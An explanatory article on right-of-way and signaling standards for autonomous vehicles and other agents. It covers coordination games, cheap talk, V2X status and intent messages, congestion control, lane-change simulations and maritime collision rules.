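# Signaling standards for autonomous agents that share an environment

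## What a signaling standard does

A signaling standard is a set of rules for what an agent announces to the agents around it, which agent gives way, and how to break a tie. Drivers, sailors and pilots have long followed such rules. Engineers are now writing them for autonomous systems, from cars that exchange radio messages to software agents that edit the same files.

Suppose two driverless delivery vans on different roads reach an unmarked crossing at the same moment. Each van is an agent, meaning a system that senses its surroundings and chooses its own actions. Each has a principal, the person or organization on whose behalf it acts. The principals here are two rival firms, and neither can give orders to the other's van. Both vans need the same few square meters of road at once. This is called contention, and it can also arise over a time slot, a runway or a source file.

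The vans can collide. They can also end up in deadlock, where each waits for the other and neither can proceed. The familiar remedy is right of way: a standing rule, such as priority for the vehicle on the right, that settles who goes first without any exchange of messages. (The maritime rules do this by naming a give-way vessel, which must keep clear, and a stand-on vessel, which must hold its course and speed.)

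### The crossing as a game

Some invented scores help show what such a rule is worth. If one van goes and the other waits, the van that goes scores 1 and the van that waits scores 0. If both wait, each loses 1. If both go, each loses 10.

| Score for this van | Other van goes | Other van waits |
|---|---|---|
| This van goes | −10 | 1 |
| This van waits | 0 | −1 |

Each van does best to wait if the other goes and to go if the other waits. This leaves two outcomes, one with each van going first, in which neither van could gain by changing only its own move. Game theorists call these outcomes Nash equilibria. The scores give no reason to prefer either one, and without a rule or messages, two identical vans running the same software can take different roles only by luck.

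If each van goes with probability p, going earns −10p + (1 − p) = 1 − 11p on average, and waiting earns −(1 − p). A van has reason to randomize only when the two are equal, which happens at p = 1/6. In this symmetric mixed equilibrium, the vans collide in 1 of 36 encounters, both wait in 25, and pass smoothly in the other 10. Each van's expected payoff is −5/6 per encounter, which is worse than the 0 it would get by always yielding to a van that always goes.

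Increasing the loss from a collision doesn't help much. If the loss is 100 instead of 10, each van goes with probability 1/51. Collisions drop to 1 in 2,601 encounters, but 96 percent of encounters are now deadlocks, with both vans standing still, and each van's expected payoff is about −0.98.

A rule that picks one van to go, and picks each equally often over time, gives each van an average of 0.5 points. No scheme could give both of them more, because their scores never add up to more than 1. The whole gain, about 1.3 points per van per encounter, comes from telling the vans apart and requires no better brakes or sensors. Real vehicles watch each other and adjust as they approach, so the 1 in 36 figure does not predict a crash rate, but the structure of the problem carries over.

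### Why agents keep to a rule

The philosopher David Lewis, in *Convention* (1969), classified situations like this as coordination problems, in which the outcome depends on everyone's choices together and each agent must act on expectations about the others. In an example very close to the crossing, a telephone call drops, and the line is restored only if one person calls back while the other waits. Lewis observes that these are different actions, but that both people can follow the single policy "call back if and only if you placed the original call." Right of way works similarly, because every manufacturer can install the rule "go if and only if you are on the right," and identical vans will then act differently depending on their positions.

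The callers hardly care who dials, whereas each van would rather go first. Lewis's account also covers such conflicting preferences. In one of the book's payoff tables, two people prefer different meeting places, but both care more about meeting than about where. Similarly, the van that yields at the crossing gives up 1 point but avoids a loss of 10.

On Lewis's theory, which *Convention for One Thought* (2026) still describes as arguably the received view, a convention is a regularity of behavior that solves a coordination problem in a group. Some other regularity would have worked as well. W. V. Quine's foreword to Lewis gives the example of traffic lights, where red could have meant "go". Expectations keep a convention in place. As *How inductive inferences can be grounded on salience alone* explains, if everyone expects everyone else to conform, each has a reason to conform, and doing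 so confirms what the others expected. The same paper notes that a driver in an unfamiliar country may find it surprisingly hard to work out whether a convention is in force and, if so, which one.

Lewis wanted to explain conventions that nobody explicitly agreed on, especially language. A signaling standard has an advantage over these because a committee writes and publishes it, so agents from different makers can start with matching expectations instead of learning them through near misses.

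Aumann (1987), in *Correlated Equilibrium as an Expression of Bayesian Rationality*, supplies a more exact test of whether a rule will hold. Let chance, or the layout of the roads, select an outcome and suggest an action to each player. The suggestions form a correlated equilibrium if no player can gain by deviating from them while the others obey. For two players, this means that for every suggested action a and every alternative b,

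Σₖ p(a, k) · [u(a, k) − u(b, k)] ≥ 0,

where p(a, k) is the probability that chance suggests a to this player and k to the other, and u is this player's score. Suppose the rule sends each van first half the time. For the suggestion "go" the sum is ½ · [1 − (−1)] = 1. For "wait" it is ½ · [0 − (−10)] = 5. Neither is negative, so the rule enforces itself. In fact any mixture of Nash equilibria passes the test, as Aumann notes. That includes unfair mixtures: a rule that always sent one firm's van first would be just as stable.

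A correlated equilibrium can do more than make players take turns. In Aumann's version of the game of chicken, both players score 6 if both yield, a lone yielder scores 2 against the other's 7, and both score 0 if neither yields. Taking turns gives each player an average of 4.5. A mediator can raise this to 5 by choosing with equal probability among the three outcomes in which at least one player yields, and telling each player only their own move. The other player's move must stay secret because a player who knew the other was about to yield would not yield. At the van crossing, mutual yielding is a loss, so nothing needs to be hidden and a public signal such as an ordinary traffic light is enough.

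The test also shows where a rule needs outside enforcement. Suggestions to cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma fail it, because the selfish move is better for each player whatever the other does. A red light at an empty crossing has a similar weakness, since a van gains by going and only a penalty or its programming keeps it in place. Even so, people seem fairly willing to comply. *Subjectivity and correlation in randomized strategies* (Forges and Ray, 2024) reviews laboratory experiments and reports that a vast majority of subjects follow a mediator's recommendations, though it is hard to separate the possible reasons.

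### When an announcement is believable

A standing rule works without messages only if both agents observe the same facts. If a hedge hides one van from the other, or the two disagree about which arrived first, they have to exchange a message. Economists call the simplest kind of message "cheap talk". Sending it does not directly affect payoffs, it binds nobody, and the listener cannot verify it.

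*Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) gives two tests for whether to believe an announced plan. A message is self-committing if, once the listener believes it, the speaker does best by carrying it out. It is self-signaling if the speaker wants the listener to believe it when, and only when, it is true. Suppose one van announces "I am going." If the other believes this and waits, the speaker earns 1 by going and −1 by waiting, so it goes. A van that meant to wait would gain nothing from the lie, because both vans would then stand still. "I am waiting" also passes both tests, because a van that said this and then went would meet the other in the middle of the crossing.

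So a van has no reason to lie about its next move here. But if both vans announce "I am going", the announcements are credible and still don help them coordinate. Farrell and Rabin compare this to two pedestrians shuffling on a sidewalk. Suppose both vans announce at once, act on the announcements if they differ, and fall back on the one-in-six gamble if they match. In the symmetric equilibrium, each van announces "go" with probability 11/16. The announcements differ in 43 percent of encounters, and each van's expected payoff is about −0.26. This is much better than the −0.83 from the gamble alone, but well below the 0.5 that a plain rule delivers.

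Farrell (1987), in *Cheap Talk, Coordination, and Entry*, found the same pattern among firms considering entering a market with room for only one. Talk helps them coordinate partially, but they cannot coordinate completely if their interests conflict even slightly. More rounds of talk limit the losses, but vans approaching a crossing have little time for them. Farrell and Rabin concede that a rigid convention may work better than talk when it is unclear who controls the conversation.

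Agents also need a shared language to communicate. Without one, it can always be rational for listeners to ignore every message and for speakers to send meaningless ones, since neither gains by changing alone. People avoid this because they already know what words mean. Machines from different makers have no shared vocabulary until a standard sets the field names, units and formats. Vehicles get theirs from standards for V2X, the radio messages they exchange with each other, roadside equipment and other road users. Each software agent that uses the A2A protocol publishes an agent card, a machine-readable description of itself.

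Agents begin to benefit from lying when their messages are about something other than their own next move. In one of Farrell and Rabin's examples, a worker wants the demanding, better-paid job whatever their ability, so the employer learns nothing from a claim of high ability. At the crossing, the equivalent would be a rule that favored the more urgent delivery and let each van report its own urgency. Every van would gain by reporting high urgency, so the reports would not show which delivery was more urgent.

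*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) shows that when the interests of sender and receiver partly diverge, the sender reports only a coarse range, and can convey more the closer their interests are. Suppose urgency is spread evenly from 0 to 1, and each van wants others to think it is 0.1 more urgent than it is, with overshooting as bad as undershooting. Exact reports would not last, because each van would exaggerate a little. Two grades can last if vans below 0.3 report "low" and vans above it report "high". Listeers then take "low" to mean 0.15 on average and "high" to mean 0.65. A van at exactly 0.3 wants to pass for 0.4, which is halfway between those averages, so it is indifferent, while vans below 0.3 prefer "low" and vans above it prefer "high". If each van instead wants to seem 0.25 more urgent than it is, even two grades stop working. If a standard requires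 competing firms to report urgency to two decimal places, they will probably make up the decimals.

People lie less than this theory predicts, as Farrell and Rabin acknowledge, but this may not hold for software that a firm has tuned to save minutes. Open channels also allow spoofing, which is sending signals under a false identity or about things that do not exist. A signature check can expose a false identity but not a false report from an authorized sender. To catch false reports, receivers need misbehavior detection, which tests signals for physical or logical implausibility.

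### Four classes of cooperation

Standards bodies sort messages by how much they require of the receiver. *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Cooperative Driving Automation* (2020), from the engineering association SAE, names four classes of cooperation between machines in traffic. The European standards body ETSI adopts the same four in *Manoeuvre Coordination Service (MCS)* (2024), a preparatory study for a standard on joint maneuvers.

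In status sharing, an agent broadcasts where it is and how it is moving, but not its plans. At the crossing, each van sends its position and speed, and the other works out whether their paths will meet. SAE's class also covers what the sender perceives around it. FAME's *Status-sharing cooperation* (2025), a glossary entry based on SAE's 2021 text, summarizes the class as "Here I am, and here is what I see" and gives the example of a roadside device that reports a pedestrian near a crosswalk to approaching vehicles. Unlike cheap talk, these reports can often be checked against the receiver's own cameras or radar.

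With intent sharing, an agent broadcasts what it plans to do next without asking anyone's consent. A van might announce a left turn at the crossing or send its whole planned path with times attached. A turn signal is an everyday example, and ETSI notes that drivers can forget to use it or change their minds. The reasoning about "I am going" applies directly to intent sharing, including the problem of clashing plans.

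In agreement seeking, an agent asks specific other agents to cooperate in a plan and waits for their answer before acting. FAME's *Agreement-seeking cooperation* (2025) distinguishes this from intent sharing by the addition of "What I want you to do" to the message. In ETSI's crossing case, a car asks two others to let it cross. Each compares the requested path with its own plan and accepts or declines. If refused, the first car can propose another path or wait its turn under the ordinary traffic rules.

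In prescriptive cooperation, an authorized party tells the agents what to do, and they comply. Examples include a red light at a crossing and a police officer's order to stop. According to FAME's *Prescriptive cooperation* (2025), this class depends only on a prior understanding that the receiver will obey commands in particular circumstances, not on the receiver's willingness. ETSI's study, however, leaves vehicles responsible for their own maneuvers and lets them decline some instructions from roadside equipment if they can justify it. They might have to record the reason for later inspection.

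The classes describe messages better than they describe devices, because one device can send messages of several classes. The 2025 edition of SAE's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Cooperative Driving Automation* treats a traffic signal's current phase as state and its timing as intent, while a red light is also a command.

Right of way underlies all four. Under ETSI's scheme for vehicles that negotiate, when two plans conflict, the vehicle with lower precedence must adapt its path. If cooperation breaks down, the traffic regulations apply. SAE says its document should not be taken to suggest that automated driving needs this kind of cooperation to be safe.

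## Broadcasting position and planned movement

Two vans that cannot see each other can apply a right-of-way rule if both broadcast their position and speed. Equipped road vehicles do this with the Basic Safety Message (BSM) in the United States and the Cooperative Awareness Message (CAM) in Europe. Both messages are forms of status sharing, and engineers are now adding intent sharing.

### The fields of a status message

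SAE International's *V2X Communications Message Set Dictionary* (2024) defines the BSM. Every BSM carries the same 14 core fields:

| Subject | Fields |
|---|---|
| Message | counter, temporary sender ID, time mark |
| Position | latitude, longitude, elevation, estimated accuracy |
| Motion | speed, heading, acceleration |
| Controls | transmission state, steering wheel angle, brake status |
| Body | vehicle size |

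The brake field covers the brakes on each wheel and the anti-lock, traction and stability systems. A van can therefore detect that a vehicle two places ahead is braking hard even if a truck blocks the view. The accuracy field matters because a position error of a few meters can make a vehicle appear to be in the wrong lane. Vehicles can also send optional data and request more from nearby vehicles, which may not respond. None of the core fields describes planned movement, and the steering and brake data only hint at it.

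A CAM holds much the same information. The May 2026 edition of ETSI's standard groups it into containers sent at different rates. Every CAM from a vehicle contains the sender's identifier, type, position and fast-changing motion data. Items such as the state of the exterior lights go out less often, about every half second, and items such as vehicle height and wiper status go out roughly every ten seconds. As well as reporting its status, an emergency vehicle can use a CAM to request right of way if its certificate permits.

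SAE International leaves the BSM's sending rate to other documents, but describes 10 a second as typical when congestion does not force a lower rate. ETSI instead ties the CAM's rate to the sender's motion. A vehicle checks its own movement at least every tenth of a second and sends a new CAM if, since the last one,

- its heading has changed by more than 4°,
- it has moved more than 4 m, or
- its speed has changed by more than 0.5 m/s.

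A van sends at most 10 cooperative awareness messages (CAMs) a second, and at least one a second even when standing still. On a straight road at 50 km/h, it covers 4 m in 0.29 seconds, so it sends about three a second. If it brakes at 6 m/s², its speed changes by more than 0.5 m/s within a tenth of a second, so the rate rises to 10 a second. Once the motion settles, the van by default keeps the shorter interval for three more messages before dropping back to one a second.

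Each CAM records when the sender measured its position, so that receivers can allow for delay. The sender must build the message and pass it on for transmission in less than 50 milliseconds. A car at 120 km/h moves 1.7 m in 50 milliseconds.

Ships and aircraft broadcast similar reports at slower rates. Through the Automatic Identification System (AIS), a ship reports its identity number, position, speed, course, heading, rate of turn and a status such as "at anchor". A large ship sends this every 2 to 10 seconds under way, depending on its speed and whether it is turning, and every 3 minutes at anchor. Through ADS-B (Automatic Dependent Surveillance–Broadcast), an aircraft sends its address, position, altitude and velocity, with separate position and velocity messages each sent about twice a second. The slow AIS rate suits ships because a ship at 20 knots moves about 60 m in 6 seconds, which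 is less than the length of many cargo ships, whereas a van can enter and leave a crossing in that time.

Both systems also transmit some information about planned movement. A ship's crew can enter its destination and expected arrival time, and many aircraft transmit the altitude selected on the autopilot. Neither system transmits a detailed path for the next few seconds.

### When the radio channel fills up

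Vehicles that send these messages share a radio channel, and overlapping messages can garble each other. Molina-Masegosa, Avedisov and colleagues (2023), in *V2X Communications for Maneuver Coordination in Connected Automated Driving*, simulated highway traffic in which vehicles broadcast their planned paths. Each message was 329 bytes and the radios sent 6 megabits a second, so each message occupied the channel for about 0.44 milliseconds, ignoring overheads. A vehicle that sends 10 messages a second uses 0.44 percent of the airtime, and a hundred vehicles within range of one another use 44 percent.

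Engineers measure this load with the channel busy ratio, the percentage of time that a radio senses the channel is in use. European congestion control uses the ratio to limit how often vehicles send messages, and Molina-Masegosa and colleagues tested two versions of it. The reactive version sets a message rate for each range of busy ratios, with lower rates for higher ratios. In the adaptive version, vehicles adjust their message rates to bring the busy ratio toward a common target of 68 percent, although in practice it settles somewhat below that.

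ETSI applies the same idea in the CAM rules by setting a minimum wait of between 0.1 and 1 second between messages. The wait applies even if the sender has just swerved or braked. Suppose a van at 50 km/h starts braking at 6 m/s² immediately after sending a CAM. With the longest wait, it travels about 11 m before it can report the braking in its next CAM. The rules limit messages most where there are the most vehicles to avoid, although very dense traffic is often slow, which reduces the danger.

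Agents also compete for airtime, and the slowdown rule is not self-enforcing as right of way is. A manufacturer whose vans ignored the limit would give its own vehicles fresher reports and leave less airtime for everyone else. AIS instead divides each minute into short time slots, and each ship announces which slot it will use next so that others can leave it free. This is intent sharing applied to the radio channel. CAM senders have no such timetable, but ETSI has them start their periodic checks at a random moment, which helps keep neighbors from transmitting at the same time.

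### What a planned trajectory contains

A receiver of status messages has to predict the sender's path from its current motion. According to ETSI's 2024 study of joint maneuvers, the receiver cannot observe the route another driver has chosen, the other vehicle's physical capabilities, or the driver's habits and comfort. Road users drive more slowly and wait for larger gaps because of this uncertainty. A broadcast plan can supply the missing information, but only if the sender knows its own position accurately. Otherwise, the plan may appear to run along the wrong lane.

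A planned trajectory is a list of future positions with times attached. In the notation of Molina-Masegosa and colleagues, it is

Z = [z₁, z₂, …, z_N], with zᵢ = (pᵢ, vᵢ, tᵢ),

where pᵢ is a position on the road, vᵢ is the vehicle's velocity there, and tᵢ is the time at which it expects to arrive. The first point is the present. In their simulation, each trajectory had 30 points and covered 10 seconds, or about one point every third of a second. A vehicle could append a second, desired trajectory, which it would follow if another vehicle made room. This increased the message to 608 bytes and began a request, which belongs to agreement seeking.

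A plan can also be sent as limits on the sender's motion, which takes a much shorter message than a list of future road segments. For example, a sender might announce that for the next 5 seconds it will stay in its lane, at between 22 and 25 m/s, with an acceleration between −1 and 1 m/s². In *Evaluating Intent Sharing Communication using Real Connected Vehicles* (2023), Wang, Avedisov and colleagues found that such a message took 51 bytes, while lists took up to 1,231 bytes, depending on how finely they divided the time. A list is easier to interpret, because limits leave the receiver to calculate the possible paths. But limits hold at every moment, not only at the listed times.

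Narrow limits give the receiver more information but are harder for the sender to keep. An automated vehicle can take them from its own motion planner. For a human driver, Wang and colleagues suggest extracting them from past behavior in similar situations, which makes them a forecast rather than a commitment. *Intent-Aware Autonomous Driving* (2023) notes that researchers mostly treat intent sharing as a choice of whether to share, without considering whether the sender then does what it announced. Its own approach makes the sender responsible for doing so. This matters more when the limits are narrow, because the receiver will then accept a smaller safety margin.

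Standards bodies have provided for plans in three kinds of message, including SAE's Maneuver Sharing and Coordination Message (MSCM), which complements the Basic Safety Message. *V2X Misbehavior in Maneuver Sharing and Coordination Service* (Monteuuis, Petit and colleagues, 2022) explains that an MSCM requesting a maneuver breaks it into sub-maneuvers, identifies the vehicle that will perform each one, and describes the "target road resource", meaning the portion of road the vehicle needs and details such as when and for how long. The message can also carry a plan outside a negotiation. In the design in *Multi-Target Maneuver Coordinations* (2026), vehicles that are not coordinating with others periodically broadcast their planned path for the next few seconds.

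ETSI's counterpart is the Maneuver Coordination Message (MCM), which was still a draft in January 2025. The third message type is the newer Release 2 version of the Cooperative Awareness Message (CAM), in which a vehicle may include a path prediction. ETSI recommends sending a prediction about every 950 milliseconds. A vehicle may send one sooner if its expected path has changed in a significant and potentially critical way, but ETSI reserves this for exceptional cases to save bandwidth.

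ETSI warned in a 2024 study that people could confuse the term "path prediction" with a trajectory, even though a path prediction need not include dynamic information such as speeds or times. At the van crossing, two paths without times show that the vans' routes cross, but not whether both vans will be there at the same time.

### How often to send a plan

Frequent messages keep neighbors up to date with a sender's plans, but they also load the channel, and messages get lost when it is crowded. Molina-Masegosa and colleagues compared three sending rules in their 2023 article. The baseline was a fixed rate of 10 messages a second. The other two rules set a maximum wait between messages, 1 second in one and 9 seconds in the other, and allowed more frequent messages only when there was a reason to send them.

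Their "Risk" rule speeds up when another vehicle is close. For each neighbor in the same or an adjacent lane, the vehicle calculates

time to risk = minᵢ [T(zᵢᴬ, zᵢᴮ) + (tᵢ − t₁)],

where A and B are the two vehicles and T is the time they would need to draw level, starting from point i of their plans. If the result is below 3 seconds, the vehicle sends at 10 a second. Suppose a car at 30 m/s is 20 m behind a truck doing 25 m/s in the next lane. It will draw level in 4 seconds, so the rule does nothing. At a gap of 14 m the time is 2.8 seconds, and the rate goes up. The two are in different lanes and may never touch, but a change of lane by either could cause a collision.

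The other rule, "Tracking Trajectories", sends a new message when the plan itself has changed. The vehicle extends its last announced plan to cover the same period as the new one, and calculates

distance between plans = maxᵢ |pᵢ(new) − pᵢ(old)|.

The vehicle sends a new message if its movement deviates from its last broadcast plan by more than 1.5 m. A lane change always exceeds this threshold because it moves the vehicle 3.5 m sideways. A lasting speed change of more than about 0.15 m/s also exceeds it, because the difference adds up over 10 seconds. A vehicle that keeps to its plan sends nothing until the maximum wait runs out, whereas a CAM sender reports every 4 m of travel even at a steady speed.

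At 30 vehicles per kilometer per lane and a maximum wait of 1 second between messages, vehicles using Tracking Trajectories sent one message a second 95 percent of the time. They had older information about their neighbors than vehicles using the other two schemes, but they coordinated fastest, measured from a vehicle's request to its receipt of the other vehicle's adjusted plan. Under all three schemes, vehicles switched to 10 messages a second during a request, and those messages got through more reliably when the channel was less busy.

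The difference grew with traffic. At 10 vehicles per kilometer per lane, every scheme took about a tenth of a second to coordinate. At 40 vehicles, with congestion control off, coordination took 19.5 percent longer for the baseline and 11.9 percent longer for Risk. With reactive congestion control, it took 172.3 and 171.4 percent longer, because the control dropped a large share of the messages. Tracking Trajectories showed no increase. Constant repetition can therefore slow the coordination it is meant to support, at least on a highway where plans seldom change and, as in this simulation, vehicles accept every request.

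When agents send messages only on a change, neighbors read silence as "no change", but silence can also mean that a message was lost. If the lost message announced a lane change, neighbors may keep trusting the old plan until the next message arrives. With a maximum wait of 9 seconds between messages, that could take longer than the lane change itself. A maximum wait of 1 second uses more airtime but reduces the time neighbors may rely on the old plan.

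### Lane changes with and without shared plans

In *Importance of Intent-Sharing for V2X-based Maneuver Coordination*, Molina-Masegosa, Avedisov and colleagues (2025) report the largest benefits from sharing plans. They simulated a 5 km highway with three lanes in each direction, at densities of 15 and 25 vehicles per kilometer per lane. Trucks made up a fifth of the traffic. Desired speeds averaged 120 km/h for cars and 80 km/h for trucks, with a spread of 20 percent either way.

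A vehicle asked for help if it predicted that it would benefit from changing lanes within the next 5 seconds but that a neighbor was in the way. It also had to predict that the change would work if the neighbor slowed at 2 m/s² for one second and then held its speed. After a short exchange of messages, the neighbor slowed down and the first vehicle tried to change lanes. The attempt failed if it ran more than 3 seconds past the estimated finish, or if unexpected traffic made the first vehicle change its maneuver.

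In the simulation's baseline, a vehicle predicted traffic by assuming that its nearest neighbors would hold their current speeds. In the other version, it knew almost exactly what the surrounding vehicles would do. The team ran both versions on a clear road and on one with a stationary vehicle blocking the right lane.

| Road and density | Method | Success rate | Successes per vehicle per hour | Failures per vehicle per hour |
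|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear, 15 | Constant speed | 57.3% | 4.1 | 3.1 |
| Clear, 15 | Shared intent | 85.2% | 4.4 | 0.7 |
| Clear, 25 | Constant speed | 41.0% | 5.1 | 5.2 |
| Clear, 25 | Shared intent | 79.1% | 6.2 | 1.6 |
| Blocked lane, 15 | Constant speed | 55.3% | 4.4 | 3.6 |
| Blocked lane, 15 | Shared intent | 84.6% | 5.3 | 1.0 |
| Blocked lane, 25 | Constant speed | 47.3% | 4.5 | 5.0 |
| Blocked lane, 25 | Shared intent | 78.9% | 6.0 | 1.6 |

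One published percentage does not match the published counts. On the clear road at the higher density, 5.1 successes and 5.2 failures give a baseline success rate of 49.5 percent instead of the published 41.0. The other rows agree apart from rounding, and the blocked road at the same density has a baseline of 47.3 percent, so 41.0 is probably the mistake. If so, the gain in that row is about 30 percentage points instead of 38, which is still large but not the near doubling that Molina-Masegosa and colleagues report.

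Most of the improvement comes from avoiding lane-change attempts that would have failed. On the clear road at the lower density, sharing intent reduced total attempts per vehicle per hour from 7.2 to 5.1, with 2.4 fewer failures and 0.3 more successes. Avoiding failures is useful because a failed attempt can make a neighboring vehicle slow down unnecessarily. Successful lane changes also happened closer to the intended time. These figures do not measure a gain in safety, because a failure here means an abandoned or late maneuver, not a crash.

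The simulation also gave shared intent several advantages that it might not have on a real road. It calculated the surrounding vehicles' future paths with the same driving models that moved them. Molina-Masegosa and colleagues describe exact knowledge of every vehicle as an upper bound, and their main departure from it is to limit the view to 500 m ahead. Within that distance, a vehicle had advance information about nearly every lane change and braking maneuver. A real vehicle would receive only each sender's best current prediction, and drivers cannot announce in advance that they will brake for something unexpected. Real broadcasts also get lost, and many vehicles send none.

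The baseline was weak. It assumed constant speed, which is among the simplest prediction methods available, while newer methods use machine learning. The team also tried constant acceleration, which is nearly as simple, and got similar results. More importantly, the baseline used only the nearest vehicles, while the shared-intent version used every vehicle up to 500 m ahead, or about 37 vehicles across three lanes at the higher density. The comparison therefore changed both the quality of the information and the number of vehicles it covered. A better predictor that used ordinary status messages from the same 37 vehicles might have closed part of the gap, but the simulation can't show how much.

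The result is best read as an upper limit on the benefit of broadcasting. It shows that poor prediction causes most of the failures in this kind of lane change, and that nearly perfect information would remove more than two-thirds of them. Tests with real radios and drivers are needed to measure how much of that reduction a real broadcast would deliver.

### Tests with real radios and drivers

Gábor Orosz's group at the University of Michigan has run such tests with researchers from Toyota, using a vehicle trying to merge onto a main road while another approaches. *Conflict Analysis for Cooperative Maneuvering with Status and Intent Sharing via V2X Communication* (Wang, Avedisov and colleagues, 2023) describes the basic method, which determines whether the merging vehicle can go first without a conflict, given the information it has about the other. The group demonstrated the method with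 real vehicles on a test track and in simulations that used highway data.

Knowing the limits on another vehicle's motion helps a driver decide when to merge. Suppose the approaching car is doing 13.4 m/s and could accelerate at 3 m/s². If the merging driver knows only the car's position and speed, they have to allow for it covering 104 m in the next 5 seconds. If the car has announced that it will not exceed its current speed by more than about 0.44 m/s, it can cover at most 69 m in that time. The merging driver can then safely go first in cases where they would otherwise have to wait.

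Wang, Avedisov and colleagues (2023), in *Experimental Validation of Intent Sharing in Cooperative Maneuvering*, tested this with commercially available radios. An on-board system used the announced plan to warn a human driver merging onto a highway. They report significant safety and time benefits. Wang, Avedisov and colleagues (2024), in *Intent Sharing in Cooperative Maneuvering*, extended the method to a more general description of intent that a receiving vehicle can interpret in real time. Molina-Masegosa and colleagues summarize that paper's experiments as showing that shared intent can reduce uncertainty about a vehicle's future path.

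These tests support the mechanism behind the lane-change simulation but not its percentages, because a merge between two vehicles is much simpler than a lane change in a stream of traffic. Sergei Avedisov and Onur Altintas of Toyota worked on both lines of research, so the two are not independent.

Toyota has also tested intent sharing between vehicles that follow one another closely. In Toyota Motor North America's *Benefits of Intent-sharing for platooning* (2025), a test vehicle on a closed track followed a simulated leader at a gap of 0.7 seconds. When the test vehicle received the leader's intent, its powertrain used 62.1 kW, about a fifth less than the 78.6 kW it used under standard cooperative cruise control. Because the leader was simulated, its announced plan could match its movements more closely than a human driver's would.

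To test whether the messages arrived on public roads, Wang and colleagues parked a receiving vehicle beside a rural highway and then beside an urban one in Michigan, while a second vehicle drove past and sent BSMs and plans 10 times a second. The 51-byte messages got through most reliably. Reception of larger messages fell more sharply with distance, so a more detailed plan is less likely to reach a distant vehicle. Messages of all sizes did worse on the urban highway, where traffic and buildings blocked the signal.

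Wang and colleagues tested how much such losses matter in a simulation that included recorded driving data. A vehicle waited on a ramp while another approached at a steady 30 mph. Receiving the other vehicle's plan gave the waiting vehicle a longer period in which it could safely decide to merge ahead. This benefit hardly changed as long as at least 40 percent of the messages arrived, but fell steeply below that. Each message covers the next 10 seconds, so losing the next few does little harm if the sender keeps to its plan.

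That tolerance may not carry over to highway lane changes. The merging driver needs one plan from one vehicle and, at 10 messages a second, has many chances to receive it. A driver changing lanes in dense traffic would need plans from dozens of vehicles, some 500 m away, where large messages are least likely to arrive. The compact format would help with distance and channel load. But it gives a range of speeds, which is less detailed than the near-exact trajectories in the lane-change simulation, so it might not prevent as many failed attempts.

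## Right-of-way rules at sea

Ships avoid collisions mainly by following rules that don't require them to exchange plans. The International Regulations for Preventing Collisions at Sea of 1972, or COLREGs, give each vessel a role that its crew can work out by looking. They apply on the high seas and on connected waters that seagoing vessels can navigate. The U.S. Coast Guard's *USCG Amalgamated Navigation Rules International & U.S. Inland* combines their text with the American rules for inland waters, which differ in some important ways.

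### Working out whether two ships will collide

Rule 5 requires every vessel to keep a lookout by sight, hearing and all other suitable means. Under Rule 7, the crew must then decide whether there is a risk of collision, and if they are in any doubt, they must assume there is. The rule's main test needs only a compass. If the compass direction to an approaching vessel does not appreciably change, the crew must assume a risk of collision.

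Software can calculate the risk from positions and velocities. Let r be the other vessel's position relative to own ship, and let w be its velocity minus own ship's velocity. If both keep their course and speed, the distance between them after time t is |r + wt|. It is smallest at

t* = −(r · w) / |w|²,

and the distance at that moment is

d* = |r + w t*|.

Mariners call these the time and distance to the closest point of approach. A negative t* means that the vessels are already moving apart.

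Suppose a container ship is heading north at 12 knots (nautical miles per hour), and a tanker 4 nautical miles east and 4 north of it is heading west at the same speed. With coordinates listed east then north, the tanker's relative position is r = (4, 4) and its relative velocity is w = (−12, 0) − (0, 12) = (−12, −12). Then r · w = −96 and |w|² = 288, so the time to closest approach is t* = 96/288, or a third of an hour. The relative position changes by (−4, −4) in that time, so the distance at closest approach, d*, is zero, and the ships will collide in 20 minutes. The tanker stays exactly northeast of the container ship until then, so the compass test also predicts a collision.

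The result depends on accurate measurements. If the container ship's radar reading of the tanker's course is off by 2°, the predicted passing distance changes from zero to about 0.1 miles (180 m), less than the length of many tankers. Rule 7 forbids assumptions based on scanty information, especially from radar. Under the same rule, a risk of collision can exist even when the bearing is clearly changing, particularly near a very large vessel or a tow. The formulas don't account for this because they treat each ship as a point.

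### Who gives way

Once there is a risk of collision, Rules 13 to 15 assign the roles for vessels in sight of each other:

- **Overtaking (Rule 13).** A vessel that comes up on another from more than 22.5° behind the line straight out from its side must keep clear. This applies to every type of vessel.
- **Head-on (Rule 14).** Two power-driven vessels that meet on opposite or nearly opposite courses both turn to starboard (right), so that they pass port side to port side.
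- **Crossing (Rule 15).** When two power-driven vessels cross, the one with the other on its starboard side gives way. It should avoid passing ahead of the other if circumstances allow.

The tanker is on the container ship's starboard side, so the container ship must give way. The same priority-to-the-right rule settles the van crossing. When two ships meet head-on, neither has priority, but both know to turn to starboard. Turning to port would work equally well if every ship did it.

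A vessel that approaches another from behind and to its right must keep clear if it is overtaking, but has right of way if it is crossing. Two crews that measure slightly different bearings could each conclude that the other must yield. Rule 13 therefore requires a crew in doubt to assume that its vessel is overtaking. Both vessels may then give way, which wastes time but is usually safer than neither doing so. The overtaking vessel must also keep clear until it is past and clear of the other, even if the angle between them changes.

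Rule 18 ranks vessels mainly by how hard it is for them to move aside. Each type in the table gives way to those above it, except that the rule does not rank the first two against each other.

| Type of vessel | Lights at night | Sign by day |
|---|---|---|
| Not under command (unable to maneuver as required, for example after a breakdown) | Two red, one above the other | Two balls |
| Restricted in ability to maneuver (for example, laying cable) | Red, white, red | Ball, diamond, ball |
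| Fishing with gear that restricts maneuvering | Green over white if trawling, otherwise red over white | Two cones, points together |
| Sailing | Sidelights and sternlight | Sails |
| Power-driven | White masthead light, sidelights and sternlight | None |

A vessel overtaking another must keep clear of it even if it would otherwise have right of way, so a sailing boat must keep clear of a tanker it overtakes. Sailing boats must also not impede ships that can safely navigate only within a narrow channel. Under Rule 12, when two sailing boats meet with the wind on different sides, the one with the wind on its port side gives way. If both have the wind on the same side, the upwind boat gives way.

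These lights and shapes are a form of status sharing that long predates radio. Sidelights also show which way a vessel is pointing. Each vessel shows a green light over 112.5° to starboard, a red light over 112.5° to port, and a white sternlight over the remaining 135°. The sidelight and sternlight arcs meet at the angle that defines overtaking, so a crew that can see only a sternlight knows that it is overtaking. In the example, the container ship's crew sees the tanker's red light and must give way, while the tanker's crew sees green and holds its course. Ships of 50 m or more need sidelights visible at 3 miles. These two ships close at 17 knots, so their crews may not see the colors until about 11 minutes before they would collide.

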